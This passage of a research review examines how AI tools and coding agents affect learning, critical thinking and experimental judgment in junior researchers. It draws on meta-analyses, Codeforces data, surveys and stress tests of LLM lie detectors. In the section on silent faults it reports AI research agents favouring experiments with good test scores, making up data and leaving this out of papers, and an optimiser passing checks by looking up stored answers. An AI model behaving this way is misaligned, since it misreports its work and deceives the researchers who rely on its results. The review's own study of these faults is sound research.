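The total is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −16 to 24 points.

This is why the result reverses when initial success is held constant. Among students whose first games met the same number of requirements, agent users no longer have better starting code, but they still understand their code less well. They therefore do worse, by roughly 14 points if one simply removes the first term from the sum.

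However, holding initial success constant undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. A student needed considerable skill to build a complete game with the chatbot, but not with the agent. Among students with equally good games, the chatbot users therefore tend to be better programmers, and would probably have extended the game better anyway. The model adjusts for the first quiz, but 12 questions can't measure every programming skill. Some of the reversal may come from the remaining difference in skill rather than from any effect of the agent on understanding.

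In practice, a junior researcher who uses an agent also keeps the better code. On this evidence, they would be no worse off at the next step of a project than a colleague who wrote everything. They could still fall behind later if each round of delegation leaves them with more code they don't understand, but one 20-minute extension is too short to test that. Faults in a small web game are also visible on the screen, which is often not true of faults in a training script.

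### An average over programming courses

Both experiments lasted a few hours at most, but some studies of programming courses have run for a term. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled the available results. A meta-analysis converts the results of different studies to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The learning analysis used 11 effect sizes from 10 studies, with 1,069 participants. In each study, some students learned programming with AI and others without it, and all then took an exam. Six of the studies were of university students, and most of the rest were of school pupils. Three of the 10 studies lasted more than ten weeks.

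The pooled effect was g = 0.14 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. It would be easy to conclude that AI makes little difference to learning, but the average combines two kinds of exam. In seven studies nobody could use AI in the exam, and the effect was −0.06 (from −0.36 to 0.24). In the other three, the students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, and the effect was 0.76 (from 0.24 to 1.28). A simple average of the ten studies would be

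(7 × −0.06 + 3 × 0.76)/10 ≈ 0.19

which is close to the pooled figure. So the small positive average comes from students who still had AI when they took the exam. Their scores show how well they program with AI, which may be worth knowing, but not how well they perform unaided.

Even among exams without AI, an average near zero doesn't mean that AI had no effect. Maier and colleagues used a model in which the true effect varies from one setting to another, around a mean of 0.14 with an estimated variance of 0.25, which is a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between

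0.14 − 1.96 × 0.5 ≈ −0.84 and 0.14 + 1.96 × 0.5 ≈ 1.12

The confidence interval is narrower because it reflects only the uncertainty about the mean. Some courses could therefore have had a loss as large as the one in the Trio experiment (0.74), and others an equally large gain.

The type of exam accounts for about 45% of this variance. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.37, so effects on exams without AI could still range from roughly −0.8 to 0.7. These ranges are rough because they are based on only 11 effect sizes, but they are wide enough that the −0.06 doesn't prove AI is harmless.

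Something other than the exam must explain the remaining differences. Maier and colleagues tested the type of AI tool, the programming language, the length of the course, the students' level of education and whether the study was randomized, and none of these explained the differences. They could not test how students used the AI, because the studies mostly didn't control it. A course in which AI explains students' mistakes and one in which it writes their homework both count as learning with AI. How students used the AI seems the obvious candidate, because quiz scores in the Trio experiment varied widely between patterns of use.

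The studies have other weaknesses as evidence about junior researchers. Only four of the ten were randomized experiments, and the other six compared groups that had not been randomly assigned. The search for studies ended in December 2025, so it excludes the Trio experiment and the coding agents of 2026. Nearly all the students were learning to program for the first time, from a syllabus, whereas a doctoral student usually knows how to program and is learning to find out things that nobody yet knows.

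The same meta-analysis is relevant to Goedecke's argument that people who learn less per task could make up for it by completing more tasks. AI raised programmers' productivity considerably in laboratory experiments (g = 0.73), but the effect was 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither was clearly different from zero. If these figures still held, AI would add little speed to make up for any lost learning. But they predate the agents of late 2026, and the gain in speed is probably larger now.

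### Eight years of practice on Codeforces

Few of the course studies lasted longer than a term. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) follows people for longer, using the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete in rated contests. The records run from 2018 to 2025, a period that includes the releases of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, in June 2021 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Users can use AI while they practise. The site has banned it during contests since September 2024 but can't enforce the ban.

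Yao could not see who used AI, and inferred it from how people submitted solutions. Someone who solves a puzzle by hand typically submits a program, learns that it fails, finds the bug and tries again, often several times. A program written by AI is more likely to pass at once. If it fails, the user often can't fix it quickly, because they don't know the code. Yao therefore looked for more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer retries within 30 minutes of a failure. Each user's score, which Yao calls the AI-prompt signature, is a weighted sum of these three measures.

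The next step was to relate this score to progress in contests. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings, rising when a user does better than expected against the others. For each user, Yao subtracted the average rating before ChatGPT's release from the average afterwards, and fitted the equation

change in rating = constant + θ × signature + γ × earlier rating + error

The earlier rating is included because weaker users have more room to improve. Among 5,283 active users who had not reached the finals of two major contests, θ was −12.24. One standard deviation of the signature was 1.48 units, so a user whose signature was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 points less (12.24 × 1.48). That is about 6% of the average gain, which was about 300 points.

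The link was stronger among people who started competing later. Per unit of the signature, the shortfall was about 4 points for users who entered between 2015 and 2018, 11 for those who entered between 2019 and Copilot's release, and 23 for those who entered after it. The last group is the most like today's junior researchers, because its members had AI available when they started competing.

However, the signature had no clear relation to rating gains (−2.4 points per unit, p = 0.58) among the 1,407 active users whom Yao could link to the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics. The ICPC is for university teams of three, and the Olympiad is for school pupils. Both hold supervised finals without AI, and contestants qualify through rounds that also prohibit it.

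Yao then looked at scores in the ICPC finals of 2023 to 2025. Among contestants who had started after Copilot's release, those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature were in teams that scored higher. A shift larger by a typical amount went with about 0.12 more problems solved, where the average was 4.8. The difference is small, rests on 67 people and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The contrast with contestants who had started before 2019 was somewhat clearer (p = 0.028).

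Yao explains both patterns with a simple model of learning. Skill z depends on the learner's own effort e and the use of AI a:

z = L(e, a), with L(0, a) = 0

The second part means that a learner who makes no effort gains no skill, however much AI they use. The model also assumes that AI makes each unit of effort more productive. Users who let AI solve their practice problems can't pass a qualifying round without it, while those who use it for hints or explanations and keep practising can. The signature would then mark both kinds of user on the open site, but mainly the second kind among finalists.

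Chess offers a precedent for this kind of use. As Yao reports, Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka found that players who trained with chess computers gained roughly 11 rating points a year, with the gains mostly among weaker players. The computer took the place of an opponent, so players still had to think of their own moves, whereas a coding agent can also take over the thinking.

The results fit the model but don't establish it. Most basically, the signature may not measure AI use at all. Practice habits did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. The latest entrants' advantage in solving problems at the first attempt was also largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest, where AI would have been most reliable. A gradual change in how people practise could produce the same pattern.

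Even if the signature does measure AI use, Yao did not assign people to use AI. Users who have stopped improving may turn to AI out of frustration, so slow progress could cause AI use. Finalists have passed an exam without AI, but they also differ from other users in other ways. Many have coaches and teammates, and finalists were more likely to drop out of the analysis because they had stopped practising. When Yao loosened the activity requirement, a stronger signature was associated with smaller gains among finalists as well (−7.5 points per unit, p = 0.04).

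The two patterns are also not exact opposites, because the rating result concerns how strong a user's signature was after ChatGPT's release, while the ICPC result concerns how much it had changed. Yao found no clear link between that change and ratings on the open site. So neither result shows that AI slowed or sped up anyone's learning. Codeforces puzzles also differ from research because they have known answers and the site marks each attempt within moments, although both can reasonably be described as a long run of attempts and failures.

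### Consultants, fraction problems, patent lawyers and call-centre staff

Data science is the closest to machine learning of the kinds of work studied outside programming courses. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether management consultants at Boston Consulting Group could do it with ChatGPT. In spring 2024, 487 consultants each completed two of three 90-minute tasks: cleaning data in Python, interpreting statistical models and predicting football results. The researchers randomly gave them either GPT-4 and training in how to use it, or training in web search and sites such as Stack Overflow. The tasks were too hard for GPT-4 alone. Consultants who had GPT-4 scored 49, 20 and 18 percentage points higher on the three tasks than those who didn't, and they came close to the firm's own data scientists on the data-cleaning task.

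Afterwards, all the consultants answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well. Members of the team wrote in Fortune (2024) that the ChatGPT users "had not gained knowledge that would enable them to become proper data scientists". That is true, but hardly anyone could become a data scientist in three hours, with or without AI. The consultants with ChatGPT got much more done and apparently learned no less than the others, which is a better outcome than in the Trio experiment. However, the ChatGPT users ended up worse than the control group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, which is more worrying for future reviewers.

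AI may also affect how long people keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues measured how often people solved problems and how often they skipped them. In the fraction experiment with GPT-5, people who had just lost access to AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it (d = −0.20). They also skipped 10% of the problems, compared with 7%, but chance could explain that difference. The gaps were clearer in a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, where people who had lost access solved 76% and skipped 8%, while those who never had it solved 89% and skipped 1%.

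An earlier fraction experiment gave a larger effect (d = −0.45), but its exclusion rule was flawed. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and solving three was much easier with AI. This removed 26% of the group without AI and 3% of the group with it, so more of the weaker participants remained among the AI users. They fixed this in the second experiment with a test that everyone took before getting any help.

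In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people without AI. The groups had done equally well on the first test, which makes this better evidence than the patterns of use in the Trio experiment. But people who had AI and said they never used it solved 89%, far more than the group without AI. Access alone can't have taught them anything, so they must have differed in some way that the first test missed. The same may be true of those who asked for hints. As in the Trio experiment, the test came straight after the practice, and people's pay didn't depend on it.

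The most relevant study of professionals over a longer period is a trial with patent lawyers by David Autor and colleagues (2026). According to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and expert associates were to draft parts of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI, and to do so again three months later. Raters who did not know the conditions would mark the results. Yao reports that AI improved the drafts while the lawyers were using it, and that juniors with AI matched the seniors. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than the control group.

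The juniors showed no average gain on that task, but more of them did either well or badly than in the control group. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others. The seniors' advantage is surprising because, under the expertise reversal effect, guidance should help beginners most. Perhaps lawyers need to know a good deal already to see what is worth learning from an AI's draft. The trial's results may apply to research better than those of a programming quiz, since drafting a patent, like research, takes expert judgment and has no single right answer.

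The strongest case for a lasting gain comes from call-centre staff. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,000 customer-service workers at a large software company, where an AI tool suggested replies in customer chats. According to Brookings, productivity rose by 34% among novice and low-skilled workers and hardly changed among the most experienced. Yao reports that during outages, when staff had to work without the tool, those who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

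Some of that improvement could come from more time in the job, and speed is only one part of doing it well. But the result is what one would expect if the workers had learned from the suggestions. Each suggestion was in effect a worked example of how to answer a customer, the same problems recurred, and workers could tell within minutes from the customer's response whether the answer had helped. The workers also stayed in charge of the conversation. A junior researcher might learn from an AI in the same way when writing routine data-loading code, which changes little between projects. They are less likely to learn this way when choosing an experiment, because the situation seldom repeats and it can take months to find out whether the advice was good.

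## What surveys show about AI use and critical thinking

Most experiments on AI and learning last an afternoon, while surveys can cover months of ordinary work, and some reach thousands of researchers. But surveys depend on what people say about themselves. People who argue that AI weakens critical thinking often cite two surveys from 2025, neither of which tested critical-thinking ability. Newer surveys cover doctoral students and other researchers, whose work is closer to machine-learning research, but they mostly concern habits and opinions.

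### Confidence in AI and reported critical thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. The team came from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research. The respondents did many kinds of office and professional work, and 59 worked in computing or mathematics. About 72% were under 35. Each described three real tasks for which they had used AI, which gave 936 usable examples.

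Lee and colleagues defined critical thinking using Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that lists six mental activities: recalling facts, understanding ideas, applying them, analysing a problem, combining ideas and evaluating the result. For each example, respondents answered yes or no to whether they had done any critical thinking. They then rated whether AI had made each of the six activities more or less effort than without AI. Because they had first seen illustrations of critical thinking such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code, a "yes" could mean fairly ordinary checking.

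Respondents said yes for 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. To find out when they did so, Lee and colleagues fitted a model of the probability p of a yes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.69 × (confidence in AI) + 0.26 × (confidence in self) + 0.31 × (confidence in evaluating) + other terms

Respondents rated each kind of confidence for each task from 1 to 5. One more point of confidence in AI multiplies the odds of a yes, p / (1 − p), by e^−0.69, or about 0.50. For example, a respondent with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking has odds of 1.5. With one more point of confidence in AI, the odds fall to 0.75, or a 43% chance.

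| What respondents rated | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that AI can do the task | −0.69 | 0.50 | < 0.001 |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.026 |
| Confidence in evaluating AI's output | 0.31 | 1.36 | 0.046 |
| General tendency to reflect on work (per standard deviation) | 0.52 | 1.68 | < 0.001 |

Beginners often have little confidence in their own work and a lot in the AI, the combination associated with the least reported critical thinking. Suppose an experienced worker rates their confidence at 3 in AI, 4 in their own work and 4 in their ability to evaluate, while a beginner gives 5, 2 and 2. Under the model, the beginner's log odds of reporting critical thinking are lower by 2 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.26 + 2 × 0.31 = 2.52, so their odds are about a twelfth as large. If the experienced worker has an 80% chance of reporting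 critical thinking, the beginner has about a 24% chance. This is only an illustration, because self-confidence is a poor measure of expertise and many beginners are very confident in themselves.

### From producing work to checking it

For five of the six activities, respondents said that AI reduced the effort in 69% to 79% of the relevant examples. For the sixth, evaluation, they reported less effort in 55% of examples and more in 16%.

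Their written answers suggest why. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from gathering information to verifying it, from solving a problem to fitting the AI's solution into the work, and from doing a task to overseeing it ("stewardship"). A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws found that it tended to invent material to support whatever he was arguing, and checking by hand took valuable time. A programmer found that adapting the AI's code to fit his own took more effort than writing it himself.

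Most people found even evaluation easier with AI, so the ratings don't show that they checked more than before. Checking probably became a larger share of a smaller total effort.

The reasons people gave for thinking critically are more worrying for anyone who expects them to learn as they work. Of the 319 respondents, 116 mentioned avoiding bad consequences and 74 mentioned improving their work, but only 13 mentioned developing their skills. One of the 13 made sure to understand ChatGPT's fix for a piece of code well enough to manage alone the next time. When explaining why they didn't think critically, 83 people mentioned trust in or reliance on AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 said they lacked time. Others wanted to check the AI's answer, but 58 had trouble judging it, often because they didn't know the subject, and 72 had trouble improving it.

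A junior researcher is likely to face most of these obstacles at once. Lee and colleagues add that people who check AI output only when the stakes are high may be out of practice when they do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in 1983. Machines take over the routine cases, so people have to handle the difficult ones without the practice that the routine cases used to give them.

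### The correlation between AI use and critical thinking

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, claims that AI use reduces critical thinking because people offload mental work onto their tools. The evidence comes from a questionnaire of 666 people in the United Kingdom and interviews with 50 of them. Gerlich recruited participants partly through social media, and 48% had a doctorate, so they were far from typical of the population.

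The questions are a poor match for the claim. The main question on AI use was how often people used AI tools, such as virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, to find information or solve problems. The questions on cognitive offloading covered Google searches and smartphone reminders. For critical thinking, respondents rated themselves on eight items, including how often they compared sources and how confident they were of spotting fake news. Someone who is bad at spotting fake news but believes they are good at it would score high on that last item. The paper says its measure draws on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, in which people solve problems based on everyday scenarios, but the published questionnaire contains no problems to solve.

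People who used AI more tended to rate their own critical thinking lower. The strength of this relationship is unclear because the paper reports two different sets of correlations for the same three pairs of variables.

| Pair of variables | Correlation matrix | Summary table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and cognitive offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Cognitive offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

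The claim about offloading depends on which set is right. Gerlich tested it with a mediation analysis, which splits the relationship between AI use and critical thinking into a part that runs through offloading and a part that does not:

−0.42 (total) = −0.25 (through offloading) − 0.17 (direct)

By Gerlich's estimate, offloading accounts for about 60% of the relationship. In a simple linear model, this share can also be calculated from the three correlations. Those in the summary table give about 57%, close to Gerlich's result, but those in the correlation matrix give about 38%. A correlation of 0.89 between AI use and offloading would also mean that the questions on each measured almost the same thing, so it would make little sense to split the relationship into a part due to each.

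The regression result is also the opposite of the paper's conclusion. With the other answers held constant, people who relied more on AI for decisions had higher critical-thinking scores. A more flexible model explained 37% of the differences in scores, but only about 12% in cross-validation, which tests a model on people whose answers were not used to fit it.

In *Correction*, Gerlich (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The correction does not mention the conflicting correlations. The table for critical-thinking scores also still has the same figures for education as the new table for "deep thinking activities", such as reading books and solving puzzles. These are different variables, so one of the tables is probably mislabelled.

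*Highly-Cited "AI Erodes Critical Thinking" Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop* (2026), from the teaching centre of the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises a critique by a blogger, N. Pookins. Pookins objects that the sample was unrepresentative, that the survey measured beliefs instead of performance, and that many questions supposedly about different things were nearly the same. The questionnaire supports the last objection, because it counts an item on cross-checking what AI tools say towards AI use, but an item on comparing sources before accepting an AI recommendation towards critical thinking. Pookins also alleges that AI may have written the paper, but the objections to its methods hold whether or not that is true.

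### Why such data cannot show that AI causes a decline

Even a flawless survey of this kind could not show whether confidence in AI reduces critical thinking or the reverse. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, confidence in AI may have made people less critical. But people who examine an AI's answers closely are also more likely to find mistakes and then trust the AI less, which would produce a negative coefficient too. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation.

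Age could also produce the correlation. In Gerlich's sample, people aged 17 to 25 used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower than people over 45. Older people may simply have had more years to learn to doubt what they read. AI use and critical thinking would then be correlated across the sample even if AI had no effect on anyone. Gerlich writes that the regression controlled for demographic variables, but the published coefficients include one for education but none for age.

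Self-reported effort is also a poor measure of ability. Suppose an experienced researcher sees at a glance that an AI's evaluation script scores the model on its own training data, and reports almost no effort. A new student studies the same script for half an hour, misses the fault and reports a lot of effort. In a survey, the student would look like the more critical thinker. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some respondents confused less effort in general with less effort spent on critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer.

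Random assignment addresses the first two problems and an unaided test the third, so a small experiment like the one with Trio gives stronger evidence about cause than either survey. The surveys are more useful for learning when and why people say they stop checking.

### What researchers in training do, and what they fear

Computing students seem to have taken up AI early. In the China Youth Daily article *当AI成为“科研搭子” 谁来守住学术训练的底线* (Wang 王, 2026), the education researcher Cai Fen describes an analysis of 14,371 questionnaires from a national survey of doctoral graduates in 2024. Use of AI for research was higher in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine than in the humanities and social sciences, and computing students were among the heavier users. Students in the sciences used it more for the later stages of research, and those in the humanities and social sciences more for the earlier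 stages. The survey predates the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, so computing students probably use AI much more now.

Software-engineering researchers work much like machine-learning researchers, since both write code and run experiments on it. For *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*, Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026) surveyed 457 software-engineering researchers in mid-2025, mostly by emailing people who had published in the field's leading venues. About three-quarters used AI for research, including 86% of early-career researchers, 79% of those in mid-career and 66% of the most senior. People interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower.

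When 136 of these researchers described how they used AI, 39% of the uses they mentioned were in writing and reporting, 24% in data analysis (including writing code for it), 21% in generating ideas and 4% in research design. Among those who used AI for research, 77% trusted it for writing and 25% for designing a study. So in 2025, these researchers mostly made the decisions that require research judgment themselves, but had AI do some of the coding through which juniors may acquire that judgment.

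Doctoral students draw a similar line. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed answers from 3,785 students in 107 countries who had chosen to take part in a survey by the journal Nature in May and June 2025. The students rated how comfortable they were with using AI for five research tasks, and a statistical method sorted them into four groups with similar answers:

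- 44% were fairly comfortable with AI for finding and summarising papers, but much less so for writing, data analysis and designing experiments.
- 34% were uncomfortable with all five uses.
- 16% were comfortable with all five.
- 7% mostly answered "don't know".

Students in their first two years did not differ clearly from students in later years. However, comfort does not measure use or ability, and none of the five tasks was writing or debugging code, which is how junior machine-learning researchers get most of their practice.

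*AI and the PhD student*, which covers the same Nature survey, reports that 71% of the students found it acceptable to use AI to support their studies, but 81% did not fully trust it and 65% worried that it weakens thinking, research and writing skills. Angelini and Lyrvall report that 53% used it for their research every day or every week, and another 31% every month or year. Since 84% used AI and 65% worried about its effect on skills, at least 49% must have done both, so many students use AI despite the worry. Neither this worry nor the optimism about efficiency that three-quarters of the students shared shows whether their skills are declining.

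Fears about training come from far fewer people in the survey by Trinkenreich and colleagues. Of the 63 people who answered a final open question, nine raised the subject, which the paper discusses under the heading "The Competence Pipeline at Risk". Nobody had asked them about training, so the number who would have agreed if asked could be much higher. One researcher worried that people no longer work directly with the data when a model can summarise it. Another, answering a question about regulation, had spent about five years learning to carry out systematic literature reviews, had just seen how easy AI makes them, and felt that it "steals the opportunity" to learn. These are informed opinions from people who have trained students, but they are predictions, and the survey did not measure anyone's skill.

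### Whether learners notice what they have not learned

People who worry about AI's effect on skills in general may still not know which skills they lack. In 2024 the psychologist Brooke Macnamara and colleagues proposed that AI assistance could make experts lose skills faster and make it harder for learners to acquire them, without either group noticing. They reasoned that people judge their ability largely by their results, and results stay good with AI, so learners see no sign that a skill is missing. Macnamara and colleagues drew on older research about automation and offered this as a hypothesis to test.

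In experiments published in 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Participants with the assistant were about 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when the AI was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the AI also made people more confident, even though it was often wrong.

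Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting the AI's answer without working through the problem. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) contrasts people who do this routinely with those who treat AI as a powerful but sometimes faulty service that needs careful review. Because Shaw and Nave controlled when the AI was wrong, their result is much better evidence of cause than a survey. But the puzzles took moments and were unrelated to the participants' jobs, and nobody was trying to learn anything. The experiments show that people can fail to notice a wrong answer, but they didn't test whether people notice when they haven't acquired a skill.

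By contrast, the evidence from programmers suggests that they were aware of learning less with AI. The AI group in the Trio experiment said they had learned less, and the students who built a game with a coding agent knew they understood their code less well, though they still preferred the agent. Both groups may have cared more about finishing.

Both sets of results could be right, because people can more easily sense that their understanding is incomplete than identify what they are missing. A junior researcher may know that they only half understand a training script and still not know which line is wrong. Wang quotes a sixth-year doctoral student in life sciences at Tongji University who sees this in newer students. He says AI-generated code now rarely fails to run, so beginners relax and assume that if code runs without an error, it is fit to use. In his field, different kinds of biological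 data need different settings, and code with the wrong settings can produce a false result that looks real. A faulty training run can mislead a beginner in the same way.

That is one student's impression, but it suggests when people are most likely to be unaware of gaps in their skills. In the Trio experiment, people took the quiz minutes after the task, when they could still remember how little they had thought about it. A junior who has had months of successful runs has much better reason to feel competent. A research group could test Macnamara's hypothesis directly by asking juniors who have worked with agents for a year to predict how many faults they would find in a broken training run without AI, and then having them look for the faults.

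## What running experiments teaches a future reviewer

Many faults in machine-learning research produce no error message. The program finishes and prints a score, but the score is too high or doesn't measure what the researcher claims. A reviewer has to suspect such a fault before looking for it, and people disagree about whether anyone can learn to suspect such faults without first spending years running experiments.

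### Faults that leave no error message

Leaked test data is probably the best-known of these faults. Researchers test a model on data they kept out of its training, because a model can memorise what it has seen. If copies of the test questions slip into the training data, the score partly reflects memory, and the model does worse on new questions. People who have labelled data themselves often notice a leak because they know how high a score can plausibly go. If two careful people agree on the label for only 90% of examples, a model accuracy of 97% is suspicious.

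An untuned baseline makes a new method look better than it is. In 2017, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned several language model designs equally thoroughly and found that an older standard design beat newer ones that had seemed better. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case from electronic design automation, the field that develops chip-design software. The team's AI agents sped up one step of a circuit-design tool, but the advantage shrank against stronger alternatives.

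Luck can make a method look better than it is. Training starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed, and changing the seed alone can move a score by a point or more. If a method's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 points above the method's mean, and the best of twenty about 1.9 points above it. An agent can run twenty seeds overnight, so a researcher who reports only the best run can show an "improvement" from a change that does nothing. Averaging a few runs is not always enough to prevent this. In 2017, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one method ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two averages differed so much that they could have come from different methods.

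Sometimes the score is accurate but measures the wrong thing. In one trial by Zhu and colleagues, agents chose circuit designs using an estimate of how each would behave physically. They found the best possible solution according to the estimate, but the resulting physical design could be worse. In another trial, a supposed circuit optimiser passed hundreds of checks by looking up good solutions it had stored. The checks confirmed that each circuit worked, and the lookup became apparent only on inputs with no stored solution.

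AI systems that run whole research projects make some of these mistakes too. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two such systems an invented classification task. When choosing what to report, both favoured experiments with good test scores even if the other results were weak, which is much like picking a lucky seed, though neither trained on the test data. Both also sometimes made up their own data or used only part of what they had, and left this out of the finished paper. Newer agents may do better.

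People usually come to suspect a silent fault when a result conflicts with what they expected. A researcher who has spent a month raising a score from 71% to 73% will doubt a method that reaches 90% in an afternoon. Someone who has never trained a model has no such expectation and may take the 90% as good news.

### An invented example: a detector of deceptive answers

The following case and its numbers are invented. A junior researcher asks a coding agent to build a classifier that takes a prompt and a language model's answer and predicts whether the answer is deceptive. By the afternoon the agent reports 98% accuracy, with working code and a clear summary.

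The agent made the data from forty templates. One template for deceptive answers was "You are selling a car with a faulty [part]. Convince the buyer that it is fine." The agent filled in different parts, collected thousands of answers and divided them at random into training and test sets. Almost every template therefore appears in both sets, so the classifier can label answers correctly just by recognising the template. On answers from ten new templates, its accuracy falls to 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

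Nobody would know about the 61% unless a reviewer asked for it. The table lists what the reviewer should request and which traditional junior-researcher tasks would have taught them to request it.

| Request | What it would reveal here | Task that teaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty examples from each set, and the code that divided them | The same sentences with different nouns | Cleaning a dataset |
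| Accuracy on templates absent from training | 61% | Cleaning a dataset |
| Accuracy when the classifier sees only the prompts | Still about 98%, so the answers hardly matter | Debugging a training run |
| Accuracy of a well-tuned simple method, such as counting words | Also about 98% | Tuning a baseline |
| A log of every version the agent tried | Whether the agent chose the version with the best test score | Writing up results |

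Anyone who has removed near-duplicates from a dataset by hand has seen how similar examples from one source are, and may have seen a score drop after deleting the duplicates.

The 61% needs checking as well. Suppose the new test has n = 1,000 answers, with m = 100 from each of the ten templates. The standard error of the accuracy p is approximately

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)]

Here ρ measures how much the classifier's successes and failures cluster by template. If ρ is 0, meaning no clustering, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 64%. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the standard error is 5.1 points and the interval runs from 51% to 71%, so the classifier may be barely better than guessing. The reviewer should ask how many templates the test had as well as how many answers.

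Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Suppose only 100 of every 10,000 answers are deceptive in real use, and the classifier is equally accurate on deceptive and honest answers. At 98% accuracy, it would catch 98 deceptive answers and wrongly flag 198 honest ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. At 61% accuracy, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

The finished paper would contain few signs of this. Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor look for faults in research by AI systems. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. The study did not test human reviewers, who may know better what to look for, but people also can't find a badly split dataset in a paper that doesn't mention it.

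Real lie detectors have had a similar fault. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published detectors that look for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. The team had models answer questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant, and falsely in a role such as a flat-earther. A detector's score was how often it rated a truthful answer as more truthful than a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Most scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But a detector could score well just by recognizing the role-play prompt, so the team placed both kinds of answer after the same role-play prompt. One detector then fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33, both worse than guessing, while two of the better ones hardly changed.

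von Klinski and colleagues also built separate tests for three misleading cues, such as whether an answer follows instructions. On one model, a detector passed all three almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when the prompts were the same. Some other cue must have misled it. A reviewer with a checklist of these three faults would have approved that detector, so reviewers also need to be able to think of faults that nobody has listed.

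### Learning from things that go wrong

Feng and Liu argue that research skill comes from working through difficulties. For example, a student who works out a loss function (the formula that a model minimises during training) by hand learns when it will fail. With enough such work, students develop an instinct for recognising results that are too clean to be true.

They argue that to judge a script, a reviewer has to work out what it should do, trace what it does and decide whether each difference matters. They conclude that finding leaked data or a miscalculated metric takes the same expertise as building the experiment. A student who delegates everything never acquires that expertise, misses the faults in the agents' work and comes to depend on agents even more. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, also worry that AI removes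 the friction that builds expertise, though they call their list of risks intentionally exaggerated.

The gap in the Trio experiment was widest on debugging questions, which fits this view. The closest evidence from machine learning comes from *Who's the Leader?* (2025), in which Bo, Zhuang and colleagues gave eight students with basic knowledge of machine learning a training script and ChatGPT. The script predicted who had a high income. It ran without errors but had three faults: the model was complex enough to memorise its training data, the data was in an order that made the training and test sets differ, and high earners were rare.

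The faulty script scored 0.16, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. The students' attempted repairs scored from 0 to 0.28, so at least one student made the script worse. Students who asked ChatGPT specific questions to test their own ideas generally did better than those who asked it what was wrong and followed its suggestions.

The students' scores correlated closely with their results on an earlier five-question quiz about machine-learning concepts (r = 0.93), though with eight people the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.99. The scores did not track the students' self-reported experience. This counts against the argument about friction, because it suggests that knowing the concepts mattered more than having done the work. But people judge their own experience poorly, and none of the eight was an expert.

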